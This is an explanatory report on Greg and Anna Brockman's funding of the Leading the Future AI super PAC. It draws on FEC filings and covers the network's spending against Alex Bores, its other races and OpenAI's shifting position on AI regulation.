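# Greg and Anna Brockman's funding of the Leading the Future super PAC

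## The 2025 gifts and what the filings record

Greg Brockman is the president and a co-founder of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In September 2025 he and his wife, Anna Brockman, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that technology investors and executives had launched a month earlier. It backs candidates who favour light regulation of artificial intelligence and a single national rulebook for it, and opposes candidates who want stricter rules. The Brockmans supplied half of what donors gave the committee that year. They had pledged $50 million in total, but by the start of October 2026 Greg Brockman had told OpenAI staff that he had no plans to pay the second half, as Stan reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026).

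### Super PACs, nonprofits and preemption

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Federal law caps what one person may give to a candidate's own campaign. The cap was $3,300 in October 2024, according to Massoglia (2025) in *Money in Politics Roundup*, published by the Brennan Center. Greg Brockman's half of the gift to Leading the Future was nearly 3,800 times that. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a critical study by the Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter campaign finance law, reports that spending by companies and very rich individuals has grown since the Supreme Court decided *Citizens United v. FEC* in 2010, and that this spending usually goes through super PACs.

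Super PACs typically spend money on independent expenditures, which urge voters to elect or defeat a named candidate and are made without coordinating with any campaign. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers federal campaign finance law, has committees report this spending on a standard form. The signer certifies, under penalty of perjury, that the committee did not act in concert with a candidate or at a candidate's "request or suggestion". This wording appears in AFP Action's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), a filing by an unrelated conservative super PAC.

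A 501(c)(4) is a tax-exempt advocacy group that may do some political work and generally need not name its donors. It can run advertisements that mention candidates. According to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, if the group avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", it only has to file an annual tax return giving the total it raised. Critics call money spent this way "dark money".

The network's central policy is federal preemption, meaning a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 there was no general federal AI law, and states were writing their own. House Republicans passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The moratorium would have blocked state rules without creating national ones. Every senator except Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to remove it, according to Massoglia. Leading the Future asks for a "national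 regulatory framework", which NOTUS called an industry euphemism for blocking states from enforcing their own AI laws.

### The August 2025 launch

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*, reported the launch of Leading the Future on 26 August. The main backers were Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm with large AI holdings. Other supporters were Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir; Ron Conway, an early-stage investor; and Perplexity, an AI search company. The network put its budget at $100 million and planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported the failed moratorium.

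In its press release the group promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority" or slow the spread of AI's benefits, along with the politicians who support them. Its two leaders were Josh Vlasto, who had worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo, and Zac Moffatt, who had run digital operations for the Republican Mitt Romney's campaign. In a joint statement they attacked opponents who wanted to "erect a patchwork of regulation", the industry's usual description of differing state laws.

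The release also described the backers as "a coalition of leading AI companies and innovators", a phrase that Piper (2026) quotes in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*. The donor list in the later filings is much narrower. It has one venture capital firm, one married couple and one AI company, which gave $100,000, plus two investors who gave smaller sums to the affiliates.

The founders borrowed their method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent heavily on the 2024 elections. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, described the method as building a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and spending on allies or possible allies in both parties. Fairshake had helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto sceptic, and spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate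 primary. People and money also connected the two groups. Vlasto was a spokesman and strategist for Fairshake, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, had put $70 million into crypto super PACs in the previous election cycle, by Massoglia's count.

Massoglia also wrote that Andreessen and Horowitz had pledged $50 million to the new network and the Brockmans another $50 million. Together these equal the $100 million announced at launch, so that figure may have been little more than the sum of the two pledges.

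Leading the Future is the network's lead super PAC and collects most of the money. Think Big spends on Democratic races and American Mission on Republican ones, so the same donors can support candidates in both parties' primaries. Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) added in the autumn of 2025, runs advertisements about legislation in Congress and the states. It need not disclose its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). The last federal committee to join, Building the Future, supports candidates friendly to data centres and began advertising only in mid-October 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*.

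### The year-end report

Political committees file periodic reports with the FEC that list their payments and larger donors. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed on 30 January 2026, covers the committee's first months, from 15 August to 31 December 2025.

| Date | Entry | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2025 | From A16Z Capital Management, LLC | $25,000,000 |
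| 22 August 2025 | From Perplex AI Inc. (Perplexity) | $100,000 |
| 12 September 2025 | From Greg Brockman | $12,500,000 |
| 12 September 2025 | From Anna Brockman | $12,500,000 |
| October to December 2025 | Bank interest | $210,579 |
| 9 October 2025 | To Build American AI | $500,000 |
| 15 December 2025 | To Think Big | $5,000,000 |
| 15 December 2025 | To American Mission | $5,000,000 |
| Whole period | Running costs | $539,408 |
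| 31 December 2025 | Cash left | $39,271,172 |

Citation Needed gives the same dates for the large gifts. The Brockmans' $25 million made up 49.9 per cent of the $50.1 million in contributions. The a16z money arrived four days before Quiroz-Gutierrez reported the launch, and the Brockmans' money arrived about two and a half weeks after the report.

The committee listed Greg Brockman's employer as OpenAI and his occupation as president and co-founder. Anna Brockman's employer and occupation fields read "information requested per best efforts", as do the address fields for both of them. Committees must try to collect these details from larger donors, and treasurers routinely use this phrase when they have asked but not yet received an answer. OpenAI appears in the filing only as Greg Brockman's employer. The company gave the committee nothing in this period, and both gifts are recorded under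 the names of individuals.

The a16z entry is easier to misread. The firm's management company made a single payment of $25 million, and the committee attributed half to Andreessen and half to Horowitz, as partners. The donor list shows those attributions as two additional lines of $12.5 million each, so a reader who adds up every line counts the money twice and gets a total of $75.1 million. NOTUS reported that the two men "each personally gave" their shares, though strictly speaking the payment came from the firm. Either way, a16z and the Brockmans had each given $25 million by the end of 2025.

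The report does not show the couple's full $50 million pledge. These filings list money that has arrived, and this one lists zero debts owed to the committee. The evidence for the full amount comes from Massoglia's October 2025 account and a later WIRED article, quoted by Ftrain, in which a person with direct knowledge told the magazine that the Brockmans had pledged a further $25 million for 2026.

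### Where the money went

Leading the Future itself made no independent expenditures in 2025. It spent about half a million dollars on consultants, lawyers and a poll, and passed $10.5 million to other parts of the network. The lead committee collects and holds donors' money, which the affiliates use to pay for advertising in particular races.

Press accounts and the filing disagree about how much Leading the Future gave its advocacy arm, Build American AI. NOTUS wrote that the super PAC had given $5 million each to Think Big, American Mission and Build American AI. In its filing, the committee reported only one donation to Build American AI, of $500,000. The filing is better evidence because the treasurer signs it subject to legal penalties for false statements, and its totals add up only with the smaller number.

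The Brockmans' money went into a common account, so outsiders cannot tie it to a particular advertisement or other expense, or rule out that it helped pay for one. The filings support only the claim that, until February 2026, about half of the donated money in the lead committee's account had come from the couple.

The filings are also less clear about where the money went. By October 2026 the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis of FEC records. A watchdog group alleges that the practice breaks the FEC's disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment. The complaint concerns who ultimately received the payments and does not affect the record of the donors.

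### The claim of $125 million

On the day it filed, Leading the Future said that it and its affiliated super PACs and nonprofits had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and entered 2026 with $70 million in cash, NOTUS reported. The totals in the super PACs' own filings are much lower. The lead committee's $50.1 million, the $500,000 Conway gave to Think Big, and the $250,000 Lonsdale's firm gave to American Mission add up to $50.85 million. That is in line with the $50.8 million in Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Bloomberg Law put the super PACs' combined cash at $49.6 million.

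About $74 million of the claimed total and $20 million of the claimed cash are therefore missing from the FEC reports. The obvious explanation is that the money went to the nonprofit side, where neither donors nor running totals are public. That explains the cash well enough but the $74 million less well, because the nonprofits would have had to spend about $54 million of it by New Year to have $20 million left. Axios described Build American AI's campaign at the end of October as "multimillion-dollar".

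A likelier reading is that "raised" included promises. At the end of 2025, a16z and the Brockmans each still had $25 million of their pledges to pay. Without that $50 million, the nonprofits need only have received about $24 million and spent about $4 million, which is plausible for a group a few months old. The network's next announcement also supports this reading. In April 2026 it said it had raised more than $140 million to date, as Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported, although the lead committee alone had taken in another $25 million since January. If the earlier $125 million had excluded unpaid pledges, the new total should have been at least $150 million. This is an inference from round numbers in press statements, and some other mixture of gifts and promises could produce them. If it is right, the network counted the Brockmans' second $25 million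 as raised before the couple had paid it.

### Later filings

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for January to March lists only one contribution, a second $25 million from a16z, dated 11 February and again attributed half each to Andreessen and Horowitz. That payment completed the firm's $50 million pledge, brought total contributions to $75.1 million and cut the Brockmans' share from half to a third. In the same quarter, the super PAC sent another $5 million each to Think Big and American Mission, and $3 million to American Mission Florida, a committee for state races. Leading the Future ended March with $51.1 million.

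Leading the Future gave another $10 million to each of its two affiliates, Think Big and American Mission, from April to June 2026 and ended the quarter with $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Those figures rule out any donor having given it $10 million or more that quarter. By the middle of 2026, it had given the affiliates $40 million since its founding, slightly more than half of the money it had received from donors.

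Transformer, a publication on AI politics, maintains the *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which lists one gift of $12.5 million from each of the Brockmans up to the end of March. In early December 2026, Citation Needed's public tracker still showed only the two gifts of September 2025. Its total for the lead committee was still $75.1 million, the sum of the year-end and first-quarter contributions.

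It is harder to establish whether the Brockmans gave in the last weeks of the campaign. Committees had to file a post-election report in the first days of December, and a contribution made in late October or November would first appear there. On 1 December, Transformer's totals from the committees' periodic reports still stopped at 30 September. Its page for Building the Future therefore showed $2.51 million of independent expenditures but no receipts, since a committee must report its advertising within a day or two but its income only at intervals. Neither tracker shows a late gift from the Brockmans, and one would be surprising after what Greg Brockman told his staff.

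### The gift to MAGA Inc. and the couple's earlier giving

In September 2025, the Brockmans made a second gift of the same size, $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting President Trump, according to the WIRED article that Ftrain quotes. Bloomberg Law's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) reports the same amount but credits it to Greg Brockman alone.

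The $25 million gift to MAGA Inc. was about a quarter of the $102 million the committee raised in the second half of 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc* lists the next largest donors in that period as the operator of the exchange Crypto.com, with $20 million, and the investor Konstantin Sokolov, with $11 million. MAGA Inc. ended the year with $294 million, more than seven times what Leading the Future had in its account, so the same sum was a much smaller share of MAGA Inc.'s funding than of Leading the Future's. Leading the Future spends in both parties on one issue, AI, while MAGA Inc. exists to support one politician.

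Two $50 million figures are easy to confuse. The Brockmans pledged $50 million to Leading the Future and paid half of it. They also gave $50 million in a single month, split equally between Leading the Future and MAGA Inc. The MAGA Inc. gift was not part of the pledge.

Massoglia wrote in October 2025, before Bloomberg Law reported the MAGA Inc. gift, that the Brockmans had no history of political giving "anywhere near this scale". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a more regular donor, had by then made no direct political contribution larger than the $1 million he gave to Trump's inaugural fund. Andreessen and Horowitz, by contrast, had already used the same method in 2024, when they put tens of millions of dollars into the crypto campaign.

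## The campaign against Alex Bores and the network's other races

The network first used the crypto industry's method against Alex Bores, a Democratic New York State Assembly member running for Congress in Manhattan. Think Big, its super PAC for Democratic races, spent about $8.2 million to defeat him, more than the network spent on any other candidate in the 2026 elections.

### Bores and the RAISE Act

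Bores grew up in Manhattan and worked from 2014 to 2019 at Palantir, the data company that Joe Lonsdale co-founded. He earned a master's degree in computer science, worked at start-ups and won his Assembly seat in 2022, according to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026), a Politico Magazine article.

His best-known bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, targets catastrophes, which his draft defined as more than a hundred deaths or a billion dollars in damage. It required major AI companies to run safety checks and publish the results. He consulted OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, and dropped a requirement for outside audits that he said the industry would not accept, according to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also barred companies from releasing models with an unreasonable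 risk of critical harm, with civil penalties of up to $30 million.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version of the Act at the end of 2025, which the industry's allies describe as much weaker. The Act requires major AI companies to report on their safeguards against catastrophic risks that could injure more than 50 people (Newsday, 2026). They must also report incidents such as dangerous malfunctions (Wright, *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*).

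### Why the network chose him

Representative Jerry Nadler announced his retirement in September 2025, a month after Leading the Future launched, and Bores entered the race for his seat. New York's 12th district is rich, heavily Democratic and full of journalists, so a fight there was certain to attract attention. In November the network named Bores its first target. Its leaders accused him of "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025).

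Their main argument, which they make against all state AI laws, was that differing rules slow American companies and help China. They say they support regulation but want Congress to write it. Josh Vlasto, one of the two leaders, also called Bores part of a "'doomer' ecosystem", meaning people who believe advanced AI could destroy humanity. He associated this view with effective altruism, a movement that uses data to decide how charity can do the most good. Bores did have supporters from those circles. In the last quarter of 2025, he raised about $420,000 from donors affiliated with AI safety groups and $364,000 from employees of major AI labs.

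Later the network called Bores Anthropic's candidate. Vlasto told Newsday that the network had predicted "from day one" that Anthropic, its investors and the groups it funds would spend millions on Bores. The prediction came true, partly because of the network's own actions. Two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First, a rival network that favours stronger AI rules, to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First's nonprofit arm in February 2026, after Think Big's first two advertisements. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who pledged about $3.5 million for Bores, said his decision "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats" to make examples of candidates.

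By then Leading the Future had accepted the amended RAISE Act, but most of its spending against Bores was still to come, so that money cannot have been meant to block the law. Adam Billen of Encode AI, a group that favours regulation, thought the aim was "to scare other legislators into submission". Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress and has no stake in Billen's side, also described such spending as partly a signal to other politicians. Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator who works on technology bills, had noticed the spending and said that she and her colleagues in other states were "all pretty nervous".

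### The advertisements

Think Big's first advertisement, in December 2025, attacked the RAISE Act as a "chaotic patchwork of state rules" that would cost New York jobs. It also showed a picture of Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency executive who had been a large donor to effective altruist causes. Think Big spent nearly $120,000 airing it, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026).

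Bores had expected the network to avoid mentioning AI, because polls showed broad support for safety rules. He was largely right from the second advertisement onwards. In January, Think Big spent $326,000 promoting a claim that he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE", the federal immigration enforcement agency. Federal agents had just killed two people in Minneapolis, and most of the Democrats in the race wanted to abolish ICE. Vlasto told Politico Magazine that the issue would be "potent" in a Democratic primary and that the network chose whatever message worked best in a race.

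City & State had established that Bores worked at Palantir while the company held an ICE contract, which does not show that he worked on the contract. Bores said he never did, that he had kept immigration work out of a Justice Department contract he handled, and that he left because of the company's ICE business. His campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter calling the advertisement defamatory. Vlasto answered by demanding that Bores publish the full details of his work and pay at Palantir.

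Bores also accused the network of hypocrisy because Lonsdale was one of its backers. Vlasto replied that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the Republican affiliate, and not to Think Big. The filings confirm this, although the two affiliates share leaders and a main source of money. By June, Think Big was calling Bores "bought and sold" by corporate interests. Fortune (2026) reported that, of the five commercials in one break during a televised debate, one opposed Bores and two supported him.

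### How Bores used the attacks

Bores treated the attacks as publicity. On the day the network named him, he said he forwarded its threats to his constituents. Newsio (2025) reported that he asked for donations from people who "don't want Trump mega-donors writing all tech policy", and he thanked the super PAC for its "partnership" in raising the issue. The Brockmans' gift to MAGA Inc. fit this message, and Newsday later named Greg Brockman among the "major Trump donors" behind the network. In one of the commercials supporting Bores during the debate, a robotic voice played an AI super PAC that Trump's donors had built to destroy him.

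Nathan Calvin, Encode AI's general counsel, told Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores was polling in single digits before the network got involved and that the backlash carried him "within a few thousand votes" of the seat. The polls only partly support this. In March 2026 each side gave its own poll to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*. Public First's poll had Bores narrowly ahead with 20 per cent, while Leading the Future's had him at 11 per cent and Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, at 6. If the network's poll was right, Lasher gained more ground than Bores by June without any AI group attacking him. Both men probably gained as undecided voters chose a candidate and the field shrank.

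### The money in the primary

Lasher won the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 with about 39 per cent of the vote to Bores's 35. Jack Schlossberg, President Kennedy's grandson, finished a distant third.

Think Big spent $8.2 million against Bores, according to Citation Needed's tally of FEC records. Most of that spending came after the start of May, by which time the Campaign Legal Center had counted a little over $2.4 million.

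Estimates of the money spent for Bores vary because reporters counted different groups. For Public First's network alone, Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* gave roughly $12 million, NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* roughly $13 million, and Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms*, about $15 million. Sledge found that the two rival networks together spent $21.3 million on Bores, which leaves about $13 million for Public First after subtracting Think Big's share. Including other super PACs that want tougher AI rules, Politico counted more than $18 million, and Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counted $19 million.

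Rogelberg's headline is misleading about who paid. The Brockmans, not OpenAI, gave to Leading the Future, and several million dollars of the support for Bores came from outside Public First. Anthropic's part is also hard to measure. Carson said that Public First had raised $30 million from other sources before Anthropic gave anything, and Sledge reported that Anthropic had barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's money on elections.

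A super PAC funded by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, spent $10 million supporting Lasher, according to NOTUS. Bores's supporters outspent Think Big by more than two to one, but spending against Bores and for Lasher totaled about $18 million, roughly what Bores's allies spent.

### Whether the network beat Bores

NOTUS called the result one of the network's first victories in a competitive election. Bores lost by only about four points, so $8.2 million of attacks could have made the difference. But Lasher also had endorsements from Hochul, Bloomberg and Nadler, for whom he had once worked. Prediction markets had him well ahead in March, when Think Big had spent less than $2 million. Nobody has published evidence that separates the effect of the attacks from that of the endorsements, Bloomberg's money or the advertising in Bores's favour.

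Even if the attacks decided the race, the network gained little on policy. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, supports a moratorium on building data centres. On election night he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." Before the vote, Carson had said of Public First, "We win either way." Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it was not "crazy to argue" that Leading the Future should have backed Bores.

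The network's muted election-night statement did not name Bores and referred to "strong and smart guardrails" on AI. A person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to run another negative campaign on that scale, and it did not. By Citation Needed's count, nearly all the money the network spent opposing candidates in 2026 was spent against Bores. His defeat may still have frightened some legislators, but others had seen that a candidate under attack could receive more than twice as much in supportive spending as the attackers spent. Kovacevich thought Bores's allies were spinning a loss.

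### The Brockmans' share of the attack

One way to estimate how much of the campaign against Bores the Brockmans paid for is to assume that every dollar the network spent came from all its donors in proportion to their gifts. The couple gave $25 million of the $75.1 million contributed to the lead committee, or one third, which would put their share of the $8.2 million campaign at about $2.7 million. Before Andreessen Horowitz made its second payment in February 2026, the couple's share of contributions was half, which would put the figure at $4.1 million. The lower figure fits better because Think Big did most of its spending on Bores after that payment.

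Treating the donations as pooled is an accounting convention, and other conventions produce very different estimates of the Brockmans' share. The couple's $25 million was enough to pay for the whole campaign three times over, and so was Andreessen Horowitz's money. No filing traces money from the Brockmans to a particular advertisement, so the filings are equally consistent with the couple having paid for all of the campaign or none of it.

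### The other races

The network made $37.6 million of independent expenditures across 50 federal races, according to Citation Needed. Half of that supported Republicans, 28 per cent supported Democrats and the remaining 22 per cent was the campaign against Bores. It spent nothing against any Republican. These were its largest campaigns:

| Candidate | Race | Position | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
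| Alex Bores (D) | New York, House district 12 | Opposed | $8.2 million |
| Darline Graham (R) | South Carolina, Senate | Supported | $5.2 million |
| Jesse Jackson Jr. (D) | Illinois, House district 2 | Supported | $1.4 million |
| Julia Letlow (R) | Louisiana, Senate | Supported | $1.2 million |
| Ben McAdams (D) | Utah, House district 1 | Supported | $1.1 million |
| Ritchie Torres (D) | New York, House district 15 | Supported | $1.1 million |
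| Melissa Bean (D) | Illinois, House district 8 | Supported | $1.1 million |

The total leaves out state contests, such as American Mission Florida's support for the Republican Byron Donalds for governor.

The network ran advertisements for candidates in both parties, tailored to each candidate's voters. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found that Think Big praised McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission promoted Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior". Neither advertisement mentioned AI. Gober's came closest, with a line about technology investment in Texas to "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Public First's affiliates also used pro-Trump messages in some districts and anti-Trump messages in others. Voters would have learned little about either network's purpose from these advertisements.

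By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates the network had supported had won their primaries, two had not yet faced voters and only Jackson had lost, according to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. A high success rate is to be expected, because AI super PACs mostly back incumbents, who usually win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how crypto super PACs spread fairly small sums over races their candidates are certain to win, which rewards friendly politicians and raises the groups' success rate. Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that Leading the Future's founders used as a model, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Such spending may be worthwhile for a donor who wants access to members of Congress, but wins in safe races are little evidence that the money changes results.

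The network's record in its expensive races was much worse. It spent $14.8 million, or 39 per cent of its total, on the races involving Bores, Graham and Jackson. Graham and Jackson, whom it supported, lost. Bores, whom it opposed, also lost, but to another sponsor of the same AI law, who is now closer to a seat in Congress.

The network spent more on Graham, a sitting senator, than on any other candidate in the general election. American Mission and Building the Future, the affiliate that promotes data centres, supported her against the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Stan put the spending at $4.8 million, slightly below Citation Needed's figure. Stan also cited a WIRED estimate that the network spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. On those figures, nearly half the money went to supporting Graham, so safe seats made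 up most of the races but barely more than half of the spending.

A week before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. Observers he interviewed thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. A poll commissioned by a rival super PAC found that about three-quarters of likely voters in three Midwestern states would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had backed them. A lack of money does not explain the low share, since Leading the Future finished the cycle with just over $20 million in the bank. The network has not explained its choices. AI's unpopularity is a plausible reason, though a group trying to gain political allies cheaply would also have favoured safe seats.

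In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) found that crypto and AI super PACs had together lost nine of the first twelve competitive races decided. Most of the money spent was crypto's, including $64 million in the Ohio Senate race, so the combined record is a poor guide to Leading the Future's own performance.

### The Delaware companies

The network routed more than $30 million through two new Delaware companies. By late October 2026, American Mission had reported spending $17.4 million through Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big had reported spending $21.3 million through Lantern Production Consultants, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's article. The super PACs listed the two companies as providers of almost everything a campaign buys, from polling and text messages to television advertising.

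The Campaign Legal Center had complained to the FEC about these payments in May. In Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026), its lawyers noted that both companies registered on 30 October 2025, used mail centres in Nevada as their addresses and had no websites. They could find no clients outside the network. By the end of April each super PAC had sent its company more than 94 per cent of its spending. The lawyers allege that the companies are clearing houses which hide the consultants and advertisers who did the work. (Their statement that donors had put over $125 million into the network is wrong, because it counts Andreessen Horowitz's $50 million twice. Koltai gives the same total.)

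The legal question is when a committee must report payments that its vendors make to others. In 1983 the FEC advised that a committee need not list its vendor's subcontractors, because the vendor was separate from the committee, had negotiated at arm's length and expected to have other clients. The FEC later took action against campaigns that had used a vendor merely to pass money to someone else. The Campaign Legal Center argues that Summit Ridge and Lantern fail the 1983 test. It has strong evidence that the companies lack other clients, but only circumstantial evidence of who controls them. The group acknowledges in its complaint that three commissioners voted in 2022 to dismiss a similar case on a narrower reading of the rule. It considers that reading mistaken and has challenged it in court.

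Before Sledge's article appeared, Leading the Future told WIRED that its practices were legal. In late October the FEC lacked the quorum it needs to act on the complaint. The complaint names American Mission, Think Big and their treasurers, but does not accuse the Brockmans or any other donor of breaking the law.

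## Whether the gifts fit OpenAI's stated safety position

Critics accuse the Brockmans of paying to fight the kind of AI rules that OpenAI says it wants. OpenAI answers that the couple gave their own money and that no outside group represents its views. Whether the gifts fit OpenAI's position depends largely on the date, because its position on state AI laws changed considerably between the September 2025 gifts and the November 2026 election.

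### OpenAI's position in 2025

In May 2023, Sam Altman proposed at a Senate hearing that the government license companies developing large language models. Lapowsky reports in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* that Altman later retreated from the idea. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. That August it put its policy work under Chris Lehane, a former Clinton White House aide who had set up Fairshake, the crypto super PAC.

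In March 2025, OpenAI proposed a national framework that would have replaced state requirements with voluntary cooperation. Under the proposals Lehane (2025) sent to the White House, AI companies would work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" to keep it informed about risks and capabilities. In return, they would receive protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. Lehane counted 781 state AI bills that year.

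OpenAI made a narrower request two weeks before Leading the Future's launch. In the letter *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked Newsom to treat a developer as meeting California's requirements if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI had just committed to both. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned against a "patchwork of state rules" that could "slow innovation without improving safety". The leaders of Leading the Future also used the word "patchwork" later that month.

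The next test was New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed on 19 December 2025 after changes that brought it close to SB 53, California's new AI safety law. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first offence and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, and that companies no longer had to publish safety plans before releasing a model. Lehane said that OpenAI still preferred a single national standard but that the two states' laws together were "a big step in the right direction".

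He was praising a law that his lobbyists had helped shape. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* reported that the California and New York laws largely reflected OpenAI's preferences. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Politico that the company had weakened the New York law by pressing Hochul to copy California's.

### The statements of 2026

In February 2026, after Anthropic announced its $20 million gift to Public First, Lehane told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company would not do the same. He told CNN that OpenAI would give nothing to super PACs or 501(c)(4) groups because it wanted to keep control of its political spending, Gold reported in *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs*. Employees could support whomever they liked.

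By May, Lehane had a new plan for state laws, which he called "reverse federalism". With Congress deadlocked, OpenAI would encourage large states to pass matching laws that together worked as a national standard. OpenAI endorsed SB 315, an Illinois bill that combined the reporting duties in the California and New York laws with mandatory outside audits. Bores had dropped such audits from his own bill.

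On 1 June, OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had never given to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign, and that the Brockmans had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity. It added, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI".

Two days later, OpenAI (2026) urged states in its policy agenda to align around SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. It still wanted preemption, but on narrower terms than in 2025. It said Congress should first pass a comprehensive federal framework, including government testing of the most capable models, and then override only state laws that covered the same risks.

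The company went further on 9 September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements for the few companies building the most capable models. He wrote that states should continue to "raise the bar" until Congress acted. He endorsed four California bills on independent safety assessors, standards for AI auditors, protections for children using chatbots, and screening of orders for synthetic genes. He acknowledged that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of them and had reconsidered after a recent jump in AI capabilities.

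Greg Brockman signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence for OpenAI on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) and *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) both list him with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Altman was giving the keynote at OpenAI's developer conference that day, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

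The accord asks AI companies to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and set up an independent board committee to oversee these measures. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the commitments "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing them and still opposed federal legislation. Three weeks earlier, Lehane had written that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He had also proposed voluntary standards as an immediate step alongside binding law, so OpenAI could sign the accord without contradicting him.

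### Brockman's reasons

Brockman told WIRED in early 2026 that he was spending more on politics because public opinion was turning against AI, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE*, a hostile account of the interview. He praised the small number of politicians who supported the technology "despite realizing it's not the most popular thing". Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics* reported that he also connected the gifts to OpenAI's mission of developing AI that benefits humanity, which he called "bigger than companies, bigger than corporate structures". His largest previous donation had been $5,400 to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign.

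This is a reason to fund a group that rewards politicians who support AI, and the network did spend most of its money supporting candidates. But that reason does not explain the campaign against Bores. On 28 May 2026, during that campaign, Brockman responded to claims that OpenAI was funding the network by saying that the money came from him and his wife, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*. He also said that month that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions. Leading the Future says its two leaders make those decisions alone, in which case a donor's main way to object is to stop giving.

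### Whether OpenAI funds or directs the network

The FEC filings support OpenAI's denial that it funds Leading the Future, but they cannot show whether it paid Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4) nonprofit.

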